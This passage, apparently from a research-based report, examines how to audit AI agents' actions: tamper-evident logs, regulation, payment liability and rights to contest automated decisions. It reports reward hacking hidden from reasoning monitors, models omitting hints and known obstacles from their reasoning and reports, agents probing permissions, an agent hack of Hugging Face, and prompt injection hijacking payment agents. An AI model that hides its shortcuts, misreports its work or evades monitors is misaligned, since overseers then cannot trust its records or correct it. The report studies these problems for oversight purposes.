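2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four.
3. It repeats this to get two hashes and then one, called the root, which the log's operator publishes.

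Suppose the traveller has receipt 3. The operator sends her three hashes: the hash of receipt 4, the combined hash of receipts 1 and 2, and the combined hash of receipts 5 to 8. She hashes her own receipt and combines the result with each of the three in turn. If the final hash matches the published root, her receipt is in the log. She can check this without reading anyone else's receipt.

Each time the log doubles in size, the proof needs one more hash. Three hashes are enough for eight receipts (2³), and twenty are enough for about a million (2²⁰). At the usual 32 bytes per hash, the twenty-hash proof takes up 640 bytes.

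A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show one to the traveller and the other to a court. Outside witnesses make this harder. The operator regularly signs the latest root and sends it to several independent organisations. Each one uses another short proof to check that the new log contains the old one unchanged, with entries added only at the end, and then countersigns the root. If the traveller accepts only roots that two of three witnesses have signed, the operator cannot show her a private version without help from two of them. The witnesses see hashes instead of purchases, which protects her privacy but prevents them from noticing a false entry.

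Zhang points out in *Right to History* (2026) that public Merkle logs already protect billions of the certificates websites use to prove their identity.

### The entries that are not there

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and its provider logs only 95. The provider can number the entries 1 to 95 without a gap and build the Merkle tree from them. All 95 proofs will verify, and the witnesses will countersign the root. Nothing in the log reveals the five missing actions, because the proofs and signatures protect entries only after they are logged.

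An auditor can look for missing entries by comparing the log with other people's records, such as bank statements or the airline's receipts. If the log omits five of an agent's 100 actions and she has independent evidence of 20 of the 100, chosen at random, the chance that her evidence includes at least one of the missing five is about 68%. Real evidence is not random, though, and the steps that would best explain a bad purchase are often the hardest to confirm from outside. A payment leaves a record at the bank, but an agent that considers a refundable fare and decides against it may leave no trace outside the provider's systems.

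Another approach is to let agents act only if their actions are recorded. Zhang argues for a "right to history", which would entitle people to a complete, verifiable record of what AI agents do on computers they own. To show that this is feasible, Zhang built PunkGo, an open-source program that checks whether each action an agent submits is within the agent's permissions and records the action in a Merkle log. A typical action took no more than about 1.3 milliseconds. When Zhang altered a stored entry without going through the program, the proof for that entry failed, as it should.

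The log is complete only for actions that PunkGo allows. In one test, Zhang submitted 20 actions, and PunkGo blocked the five forbidden ones without recording them. An owner reading this log would not learn that her agent had repeatedly tried to exceed its permissions, although Zhang notes that developers could add a setting to record such attempts. PunkGo also doesn't check whether the results it records are true, because the agent carries out the actions and reports the results itself.

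Anyone with full administrative access to the computer can also stop PunkGo and rebuild the log. The design protects an owner from her agent, but other people still have to trust the owner. Scott Shambaugh, for example, could not have relied on a log that MJ Rathbun's operator could rewrite. Sending the roots to witnesses would largely solve this problem. PunkGo can already export signed roots for that purpose, but Zhang has not yet set up the outside witnessing.

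### What the log needs to contain

A log can be accurate and have no missing entries, yet still lack the detail needed to establish what an agent did. Nian and colleagues propose five conditions an audit must meet to support a firm conclusion. The table applies them to the ticket.

| Condition | Auditor's question | What the traveller's case needs |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Each search, its results and the final order |
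| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Failed attempts, retries and requests for approval |
| Policy checkability | Did it break a rule? | The refund terms of the fare |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | Every agent and tool that handled her request |
| Evidence integrity | Can the evidence be trusted? | Signed entries that nobody can quietly change |

The third condition is the most useful for her. Under this framework, a check against a rule has three possible results: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. If the provider's log has fields for the flight and the price but none for refund terms, it can't show whether the agent followed the rule "buy only refundable fares". Logging more purchases in the same format would not help. Nian and colleagues restrict their method to rules that software can check against recorded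 fields. A person would have to judge whether the agent looked hard enough for a refundable fare.

The paper supports its framework with three sets of measurements. The first is a scan of six prominent open-source agent projects, which found 617 security weaknesses and rated 44% of them critical. This is indirect evidence about audit trails. A tool that accepts unchecked input from a model may well produce unreliable records, but the scan did not examine the records themselves.

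The second concerns Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's actions before they take effect, applies rules to them and writes signed, hash-chained records. It blocked all 48 test attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, too short for a shopper to notice, so providers can hardly object that good records would slow their agents. However, Aegis did not capture the full chain of delegation, so its records might not show which agent lost the traveller's instruction.

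The third deals with missing logs. The researchers hid a statistical pattern in each agent's text, so that someone with the right key could later work out which agent had written what. In groups of four to six agents, this identified the source of 82–87% of the text. In a harsher test, with every agent's identifier removed, the figure was 21–24%, compared with at most 4% for other methods. That might give an investigator a lead, but it would be weak evidence in a dispute.

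All three sets of results come from the researchers' own tools, and the researchers did not fully audit any working system. They also studied only open-source projects, while the traveller's agent would probably be a commercial product.

The idea that agents should leave a usable trail has broad support. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include auditability among ten principles for managing agents in a companion to the Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They want developers to build detailed logs and a screen where users can inspect what an agent did for them. They also want the companies that deploy agents to protect the logs from tampering, and whoever coordinates several agents to keep their trails consistent. The logs need to be kept secure because they may contain users' private information.

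The principle requires that "authorised parties" be able to reconstruct what an agent did. The screen for users would help the traveller examine her own agent. It would help the Delta passenger less, since she was dealing with the airline's agent, and the principle does not settle whether someone in her position counts as authorised.

### Should the log include the model's reasoning?

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Bengio and colleagues want developers to log it, including the plans a model rejected and the information that influenced it. In the traveller's case, this log could be the best evidence available. A line such as "no refundable fares under $600, so I will take the cheapest" would show that the agent had understood her instruction and disregarded it.

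Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, led an inquiry into how a group of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He wrote that the inquiry would have been much harder without the reasoning transcripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

But the model generates the text, and may leave out what drove the decision. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. These models are now old. Later researchers also showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned, so an omission does not necessarily make the explanation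 false.

Training can make a model more likely to leave things out of its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Google looked for reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the task properly. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while shortcut-related vocabulary in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

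This could badly mislead an auditor. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, it would have mentioned about 89 of them. After a 26% increase, it would have taken 126 by the end and mentioned about 80. An auditor who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would think the problem had eased slightly, when it had grown by about a quarter. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the model to mention fewer of its shortcuts. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had already reported that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" mostly taught it to hide them, and recommended that developers avoid such penalties.

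Agents may also leave obstacles out of the reports they give when they finish a task. OpenAI reported in its November 2026 safety document that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than an earlier model (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Such an agent might find no suitable refundable fare, buy a different ticket and tell the traveller only that her flight was booked. An agent's own summary is therefore a poor substitute for a log of its actions, which would include the failed search.

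Sometimes an agent produces no written reasoning to log. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, some of the model's successful simulated attacks contained only actions, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

Reading an agent's reasoning can make a reviewer less accurate. Exame reports a simulation in which the UK's AI Security Institute used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations in logs of GPT-6 Astra's work. It missed 19% of the logs that contained a violation when it read only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. Nobody has explained the difference, and the number of logs is not public. The two models are also closely related and may share blind spots. In other experiments, however, reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems they had missed when they saw only the actions. It is probably safest for a reviewer to examine the actions and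 reach a provisional view before reading the model's explanation.

A tamper-evident log can prove that a model produced certain words before it acted. If those words show that the agent disobeyed an instruction, they are strong evidence against the provider, which has little reason to invent them. An innocent explanation is much weaker evidence that the agent behaved properly, and the absence of any explanation is weaker still. A court that gave incriminating and innocent explanations equal weight would favour the providers whose models wrote the most reassuring reasoning.

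If providers regularly lost cases because of what their models had written in these logs, they would have a motive to train the models to write more innocent-looking reasoning. Google's result suggests that this would damage the evidence without improving the agents' conduct. Providers should therefore keep the reasoning for investigators, but their liability should depend on what the agents did.

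### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI for assessing people's creditworthiness or choosing job applicants. Three articles divide up the work:

- Article 12 requires the system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates.
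- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
- Article 26 places the same minimum on deployers, the organisations that use the system, for the logs under their control.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, the date Zhang gives, but the EU postponed them earlier that year. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

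Even then, they would probably not help the traveller. Booking flights and refusing refunds are not on the high-risk list, so neither her agent's provider nor the airline would have to keep logs under these articles. Someone whose loan application an AI agent had rejected would be better placed, but six months is a short time for a legal dispute. If the customer sued after a year, the bank might have lawfully deleted the logs. Regulators can demand the logs, but none of the three articles entitles the customer to a copy.

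Bengio and colleagues see regulators converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive. Article 12 explicitly requires only that logs be automatic, so a company could keep them in a database that its own staff can edit and still argue that it complied. Technical standards may require more, and in any case, a cautious company would want records that a court would believe.

### What securities regulators learned

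Financial markets dealt with fast automated transactions long before AI agents. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour, in what is now called the flash crash. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and its counterpart for futures took almost five months to publish a full account. Exchanges and brokers had kept plenty of records, but in separate systems and different formats, and investigators had to piece them together.

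In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to create a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. It records every order for American shares and listed options from when a customer places it, through any changes, to the trade or cancellation. Firms must synchronise their clocks and report each day's activity by the next morning. Building the database took far longer than planned. The exchanges replaced their first contractor in 2019, and brokers did not start reporting until 2020, ten years after the crash.

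By 2025 the central system had an annual budget of roughly $250 million, on top of what brokers spent on their own reporting. Critics also objected to a government-mandated database of nearly everyone's trades, which hackers might steal and officials might search without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. Some investors challenged it in court as an unconstitutional search. The SEC gradually gave way, dropping Social Security numbers in 2020 and ending the requirement to report the names, addresses and birth years of most individual American investors in February 2025. That July a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's order on how to divide the costs, and the agency's chairman began a review of the whole project. The database was still running at the end of 2025.

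The Consolidated Audit Trail has a major advantage over any company's private log because several firms handle the same order and each must report it, so a missing report usually shows up as a mismatch. A Merkle tree cannot provide this check on completeness. But the check works only for activity the system covers. The regulators' report on the flash crash traced much of the selling to one very large automated order for stock-index futures, which the database does not cover. If the database had existed in 2010, it would have made the investigation much faster but would not have contained that order.

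A central database of everything AI agents buy would be far more intrusive than one of share trades, and there are many more shops than stockbrokers. The parts of the securities system worth copying are cheaper: a common format, accurate clocks and a shared reference number for each transaction. The provider, the airline and the bank could each keep their own records and combine them only when someone disputed a purchase. If the traveller complained, an investigator could match the three sets of records in minutes and start with any order that appeared in only two of them.

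## Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing?

Suppose an investigator compares everyone's records and finds that the traveller's agent dropped the word "refundable" before it searched for flights. The traveller now knows what went wrong, but she has still lost $580. Whether she gets it back depends largely on how she paid and how the law classifies the failure.

### Four ways to lose $580

The same loss could have come about in four ways:

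- **Theft.** A thief steals her card details from the agent's provider and buys himself a ticket.
- **Exceeded authority.** Her agent buys a non-refundable ticket although she asked for a refundable one. This is what actually happened.
- **Poor choice.** Her agent follows every instruction but chooses badly. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq gives the example of a connecting flight that leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags.
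- **Merchant failure.** The airline sells her a refundable ticket and then refuses the refund, or never provides the flight.

Three sets of American rules could apply. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E cover debit cards, and the Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z cover credit cards. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, covers business payment orders, such as a company's instruction to its bank to wire money. The table shows how each set of rules divides the loss between the payer and her bank.

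| Failure | Debit card | Credit card | Business payment order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Bank, except for $50 to $500 | Bank, except for $50 at most | Often the business |
| Exceeded authority | Traveller | Traveller | Business |
| Poor choice | Traveller | Traveller | Business |
| Merchant failure | Traveller, unless card-network rules help | Bank, if she disputes it in time | Business |

Consumers have good protection against theft. According to *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025), a debit-card holder who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning of the theft can lose no more than $50. If she waits longer and the thief buys the $580 ticket after those two days, she could lose $500. Her liability becomes unlimited only for further thefts more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the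 first one. The bank cannot make her pay more for being careless, and card networks usually promise to charge her nothing.

Credit cards are safer still. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized charges to $50, and the cardholder owes nothing if a thief ordered online using only the card number and other details printed on the card.

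A business has much less protection. Under Massachusetts General Court's *Section 4A-202*, a bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure for checking payment orders. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer must pay even for an order that nobody authorised. The main exception, in the Code of Virginia's *§ 8.4A-203. Unenforceability of certain verified payment orders*, requires the customer to prove that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who got access through a source it controlled. This would be hard to prove after a break-in at the agent's provider, because the business had probably entrusted the provider with payments.

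The business can protect itself by giving its bank written restrictions. If it had forbidden payments above $500, a bank that sent the $580 anyway could not rely on the security procedure. Restricting payments to refundable fares would not help, because the bank sees the amount and the payee but not the fare rules.

### Why handing over a card counts as permission

Regulation E protects people from transfers made by someone "without actual authority", and the traveller's agent had no authority to buy that ticket. But the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* excludes from this protection transfers made by a person the consumer gave the card or code to. The commentary's example is a relative or co-worker who overspends. The consumer is fully liable until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

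It probably would not help her to argue that software is not a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organisation. If the provider is the person who received her card details, the exclusion applies. If the agent is only her tool, she made the transfer herself, so it was not unauthorised. The definition of an unauthorised transfer also requires that she received no benefit, and she has a ticket in her own name.

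The result is the same under Regulation Z because of apparent authority, the rule that probably also binds her to the airline. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company gave a pilot a card to buy jet fuel for certain flights only. He used it for others, and the company had to pay. A later appeals court ruling published by FindLaw relies on that case in saying that Congress left such questions mainly to agency law. Under *Stieger v. Chevy Chase Sav. Bank, FSB*, the $50 limit does not cover charges made with apparent authority.

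The Mondaq analysis considers the position between users and banks largely settled, whether a human or an AI holds the credentials. That seems right when an agent makes an ordinary mistake, but less certain when an attacker has hijacked the agent. The commentary to Regulation E counts a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained the card details by fraud. An attacker who hides instructions on a web page may never see those details, because the victim's agent makes the payment. The bank could call this a trusted helper exceeding its authority, and the victim could call it fraud. The victim has the better argument, since nobody would say she had lent the attacker her card, but the regulation does not address this situation.

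### When the merchant is at fault

If the airline had broken its promise, the traveller would be much better off having paid by credit card. The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* treats a charge for something "not delivered … as agreed" as a billing error. She has 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to notify the card issuer in writing, and she doesn't have to complain to the airline first. The issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles and no later than 90 days. Meanwhile, she can withhold the $580, and the issuer may not report her as late in paying it.

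Regulation Z also lets a cardholder raise against the card issuer most claims she has against the merchant. She must first try to settle with the merchant, the purchase must exceed $50, and it must usually have taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address. The right covers only the part of the price she still owes, and it excludes tort claims. When Air Canada's chatbot misled Jake Moffatt, he won for negligent misrepresentation, which American courts generally treat as a tort. A cardholder in his position would do better to argue that the airline broke its contract.

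None of this applies to the ticket itself. The airline delivered what her agent agreed to buy, and a dispute over the quality of something she accepted is not a billing error. The Mondaq analysis warns that people who dislike an agent's choice will be tempted to describe it as a delivery failure. The merchant would then usually bear the loss, even though it sold what the agent ordered.

Regulation E has no equivalent right for debit cards. A debit-card holder whose airline fails her must rely on the card network's own procedure or sue.

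### Rights that undo a purchase

Some rights let a buyer cancel without showing that anyone was at fault. The most useful one for this traveller comes from American airline rules. For flights booked at least a week ahead, airlines must either hold a reservation for 24 hours without payment or let the customer cancel within 24 hours for a full refund. Most airlines offer the refund. The traveller discovered the mistake only when her plans changed, but if her agent had promptly sent her a receipt stating that the fare was non-refundable, she could have recovered the whole $580 the same day.

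Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is broader but fits her case badly. It lets an individual avoid the effect of an error they made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must promptly report the error, return what they received, and not have benefited from it. For example, someone who types "11" instead of "1" into a shop's ordering agent could cancel if the agent placed the order without showing a confirmation. The shop's terms cannot remove this right.

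Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads the section more broadly and suggests that people may be able to avoid purchases by shopping agents that gave them no chance to correct an error. The wording does not support this when the buyer's own agent made the mistake, because the error must be "made by the individual", and the traveller gave the right instruction. The official comment classes a mistake by an electronic agent as a system error, which the ordinary law of mistake covers.

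If she had forgotten to type "refundable", the mistake would be hers, and she could argue that the shopping agent belonged to its provider and was therefore "another person's". But section 10 undoes her dealings with the person whose agent she was using. That might release her from an obligation to the provider while the airline, which was not involved in her mistake, kept the $580.

Section 10 also lets two parties agree on a security procedure for detecting errors. If only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* suggests that a shopper and a retailer could agree on a spending limit for the shopper's agent. Similarly, if a buyer and an airline agreed to check for refundable fares, an airline that skipped the check might have to undo the sale. This is the most promising use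 of section 10 for mistakes by a buyer's own agent, but the airline must agree to the procedure. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes the effects of these error rules as largely untested.

Companies have good reason to use a confirmation screen, because it defeats the main section 10 right. Google's agentic checkout, for instance, asks the user to authorise the purchase, the payment method and the delivery address, then checks that the price matches. This prevents some errors, but a traveller who quickly approves a screen without refund terms gives up her best argument for little benefit.

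European consumers have a stronger right. They can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of delivery for goods, or of the contract date for services. They don't have to give a reason, so the right applies whether the buyer, her agent or the shop made the mistake. Since 19 June 2026, traders that sell online must also provide a clearly labelled withdrawal function on their website throughout the 14 days. Once the customer confirms her decision, the trader must send an acknowledgement with the date and time.

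The right covers an unwanted television or pair of shoes, though the buyer may have to pay to send it back. It does not cover passenger transport, hotel rooms for particular dates, or goods made to order, so the flight purchase would be final in Paris as well as in Boston. These exceptions protect sellers who cannot easily resell what a customer cancels or returns, but they also remove protection for travel, one of the main things people use agents to buy.

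### European and British payment rules

The EU's second Payment Services Directive still governs these payments, although EU institutions agreed on a replacement regulation in November 2025. A payment is authorised if the payer consented in the form she agreed with her bank. If a payment was unauthorised, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day. She may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone used her lost or stolen card, and all of it if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. She has at most 13 months to report the payment.

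Two features of the directive may help people who use agents. The bank must prove that the customer authorised a disputed payment, and a record that someone used her card is not necessarily enough. The directive also has no equivalent of Regulation E's clause on cards that a consumer hands to someone else. A customer whose agent paid without her approval could therefore argue that she never consented. The bank would reply that she consented by setting up the agent, or that sharing her credentials was grossly negligent.

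Such cases should be rarer in Europe. Most online payments there require strong customer authentication, in which the customer approves a specific amount and payee with two kinds of proof, such as her phone and her fingerprint. Agents can avoid this step only through exemptions, such as those for small payments. If the traveller approved a €580 payment to the airline on her phone, she authorised it, even if the screen showed nothing about refunds.

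British payment law is similar, with a limit of £35 instead of €50. British credit-card holders are also protected by section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which makes the card issuer jointly liable for the seller's breach of contract or misrepresentation if an item costs more than £100 and no more than £30,000. Unlike the American right, this one has no 100-mile limit. It would help her if the airline had lied about the fare, but not if her agent had chosen the wrong one.

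### Chargebacks and network rules

Most disputes over card purchases never reach a court. They go through chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank reverses a payment under the card network's rules:

1. The cardholder complains to her bank, usually within about 120 days.
2. The bank chooses the network's category that fits the complaint, such as fraud or goods not received, and reclaims the money from the merchant's bank.
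3. The merchant accepts the loss or sends evidence that the charge was proper.
4. If the two banks still disagree, the network decides.

Chargebacks also cover debit cards, so they partly fill the gap in Regulation E. But the usual grounds for a chargeback don't include an agent's honest mistake. The traveller could not truthfully claim fraud, and the ticket matched its description. The procedure also doesn't involve the agent's provider, unless the provider was the seller. Shopify's *Agentic Storefronts Supplemental Terms of Service* keeps the merchant as "seller of record" when a customer buys through an AI company's interface. A successful chargeback would therefore take the money from the merchant, even if the AI company's agent had caused the mistake.

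Visa and Mastercard have issued rules or guidance for agent payments, according to the Mondaq analysis. Visa requires the agent's provider to register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of the transaction. A provider that complies is likely to avoid network fines, but its customers can still sue it for exceeding their instructions. Large merchants may be able to pass losses on to the provider by contract, but small ones seldom have the bargaining power.

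AP2 was designed partly to address agent error. Its first version, v0.1, raises the question of whether the user, the agent's developer, the merchant or the payment network should be responsible for a mistaken purchase. It is meant to supply evidence the networks can use to determine liability, and merchants may submit the signed mandates when they contest a chargeback.

That version would have given the traveller better evidence than its successor. Its mandate for unattended purchases could include refundability as a criterion, along with a plain-language statement of how the agent understood her request. A mandate that read "refundable flight, up to $600" would have proved that she asked for a refundable ticket. One that read "flight, up to $600" would at least have shown that the agent dropped "refundable" before she signed, though the airline could reply that she had approved the shorter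 wording. The designers left full support for unattended purchases to later versions, and v0.2 has no constraint on refund terms.

A retailer's terms can decide who pays before any dispute begins. Target changed its terms on 22 March 2026 so that purchases by an authorised Gemini shopping agent are "considered transactions authorized by you", as TechSpot reported. Customers must review what the agent does and promptly report anything they believe was unauthorised, according to the clause reproduced by ConductAtlas. Target does not guarantee that the agent will act as they intend. Its ordinary return policy still applies, according to Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant*, and for a small mistake, such as a lamp in the wrong colour, an easy return is more useful to the customer than a strong legal claim.

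### American Express's promise

American Express announced the clearest exception on 14 April 2026. Under the terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the company would cover an agent's mistakes if:

- the customer paid with an eligible American credit card
- the agent was registered with American Express and used its developer kit
- the agent sent the company a statement of what the customer wanted, which she had authenticated
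- the purchase departed from that statement
- the customer had first tried to return it, where possible

The cover includes the full price and other reasonable costs that result directly from the error. American Express may reject claims based on subjective requests, such as the "best" hotel or a "really nice" one. "Refundable" is easy to verify, so the traveller's claim should succeed. A claim over the customs connection would be harder to win, because the agent followed every instruction she gave.

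Her claim would still depend on what the agent sent. If the agent dropped "refundable" before recording her request, a nonrefundable purchase would match the record, and American Express could refuse to pay.

American Express worded its promise of protection against incorrect AI purchases as something it would offer "in the future", and it may change the terms at any time. In April it was still developing its system for registering agents. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published on 12 November 2026, nonetheless describes American Express as the only credit-card provider that offers such protection. Customers should check that the cover is active for their card and agent before relying on it.

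The promise shows that at least one payment company thinks agent errors may be insurable. American Express is unusually well placed to try insuring them because it issues cards, runs the network and deals directly with merchants, so it sees both sides of a purchase. A bank that issues Visa cards would need information from several other companies to see both sides.

### Where should the loss fall?

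Another legal article on Mondaq uses the term "misauthorized" for the difficult cases, in which the customer gave a genuine agent some authority and the merchant acted in good faith, but the customer never agreed to the result. Payment rules that classify purchases only as authorised or unauthorised leave the customer with the loss.

A common test in law and economics, which Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), places a loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Suppose an agent overlooks a traveller's request for a refundable fare once in every 1,000 bookings, and each mistake costs $580. The average loss is 58 cents a booking. If the traveller values her time at $20 an hour and needs two minutes to read the fare rules, checking takes 67 cents' worth of her time, which is more than the average loss. An automatic check that costs the provider 5 cents a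 booking and catches nine mistakes in ten would prevent 52 cents of loss per booking. But a provider that never pays for the mistakes has little financial reason to run the check.

These figures are invented, but a provider does have the advantage they illustrate, because it can build one check and use it for millions of customers. It also holds the most important evidence, which is the instruction and the record of the search. The airline could help by publishing its refund terms in a form that software can read, but it did not know what she had asked for. The bank knew less than either, but it can refund a customer quickly and is better able than she is to recover the money from another company.

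The best arrangement would therefore depend on what went wrong. Banks should keep bearing most losses from theft, because they can detect suspicious payments, and merchants should pay when they mislead or fail to deliver. When an agent disregards an express instruction, the bank should refund the customer and recover the money from the provider. Users should normally bear the cost when an agent follows their instructions but chooses poorly. Otherwise providers would be refunding people who had changed their minds, and honest customers would pay through higher fees.

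People could abuse this scheme by inventing instructions after the purchase. To prevent that, the provider could give the customer a signed copy of her instruction when she gives it. The provider should lose the dispute if it cannot produce that record, as European banks must prove that a customer authorised a payment. Card networks could add the missing step to chargebacks without new legislation, since Visa already requires providers to register and keep records. The scheme would not help someone who runs an open-source agent on her own computer, because she would be both user and provider.

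No figures appear to have been published on how many agent purchases end in disputes, or on who pays. In April, Fortune (2026) described adoption as relatively limited. Visa's test of shopping agents suggests that mistakes could be common, but many people keep or return an unsuitable item rather than dispute the charge. Card networks could provide the missing figures by marking agent purchases in their dispute records and publishing the results for each type of failure. If agents rarely exceeded their instructions, covering the resulting losses would cost providers very little.

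## Can a person get an agent's decision reviewed and reversed?

A card dispute may recover a payment, but it cannot help someone whose loan, insurance claim or benefit was refused by an institution's agent. That person needs someone with the authority to review the decision. The traveller needs a review too, but it may not help her, because the airline's refund agent applied the fare rules correctly and a human reviewer following the same rules would also refuse. The Delta passenger had a much stronger case, and anyone able to restore her booking could have fixed the problem.

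### The steps of a challenge

American public agencies have long had to give people notice of a decision and a chance to object. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues considered how to preserve this when governments use AI, in a workshop report called *Challenging the Machine* (2024). Private companies often have no such duty, but a challenge to their decisions needs much the same steps. Suppose a bank's agent misreads an applicant's monthly income of $4,500 as $450 and refuses her a loan. To get this corrected, she needs:

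1. Notice. The bank tells her that it has refused the loan, that software made the decision, and how to object. Without this she may assume that a person weighed her case, and give up.
2. Reasons. The bank tells her that her income was too low. Otherwise she may send a better reference when the problem was her payslip.
3. Access to the record. She sees the figure of $450. If she knows only that her income was "insufficient", she can argue that $4,500 is plenty without discovering that the bank never considered it.
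4. A reviewer with the power to change the outcome. Without one she may end up like the Delta passenger, talking to staff who say they cannot help.
5. A deadline. If the bank takes three months, somebody else will have bought the house.
6. Correction of similar cases. The bank looks for other applicants whose payslips had the same layout. Otherwise each of them must find the error and appeal alone.

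Institutions have the least reason to take the last step, fixing the error behind a wrong decision, because it costs them money and the person who complained is already satisfied. A single challenge can uncover a systemic error, as Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out, but only if someone looks for it. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) cites the head of an American nursing-home association, who had helped residents of his homes appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays, "winning every time". Each win corrected one decision but didn't stop the insurer from making the same one again.

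### What the law guarantees

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents, or legislation allows it. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can insist on human intervention, give their side and contest the decision, and the organisation normally has a month to respond. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

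A refused loan clearly qualifies, but a refused €580 refund may not be significant enough, although regulators read the article broadly. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, accepts in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that even a platform's choice of which posts to show someone could be a "decision" if the consequences are serious.

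Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made Article 22 harder to avoid. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a lender rejected a loan applicant after a German credit agency scored the applicant. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same logic, an airline should not escape Article 22 by having an employee send out whatever its AI agent recommends on refunds.

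In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of how the credit agency had used her data to reach its result. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a copy of the formula would not. If the agency claimed that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the material to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

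That approach suits AI agents rather well. Nobody can be sure that a model's written reasons are its real ones, but the bank could run the application again with the income corrected and report the result. The agent may not answer the same way each time, so the bank should do this more than once.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments. The change would have allowed automated decisions under certain conditions, instead of prohibiting them with exceptions, according to the digital rights network EDRi (2026). It would also have let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even when a person could have made it. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that national governments removed the change from their compromise text. They agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according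 to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Talks will begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position, and the original Article 22 applies in the meantime.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one that assesses credit or eligibility for public benefits. The person can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, but the article gives her no right to a new decision. The EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, but Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so lawyers can argue about whether it already applies.

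American law entitles a rejected loan applicant to reasons but does not require the lender to reconsider. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must also give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. "You did not reach our minimum score" is not specific enough. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to a free copy and lets her dispute errors in it. That might not help the applicant in the example, because the bank's own agent misread the payslip and the credit report could be accurate.

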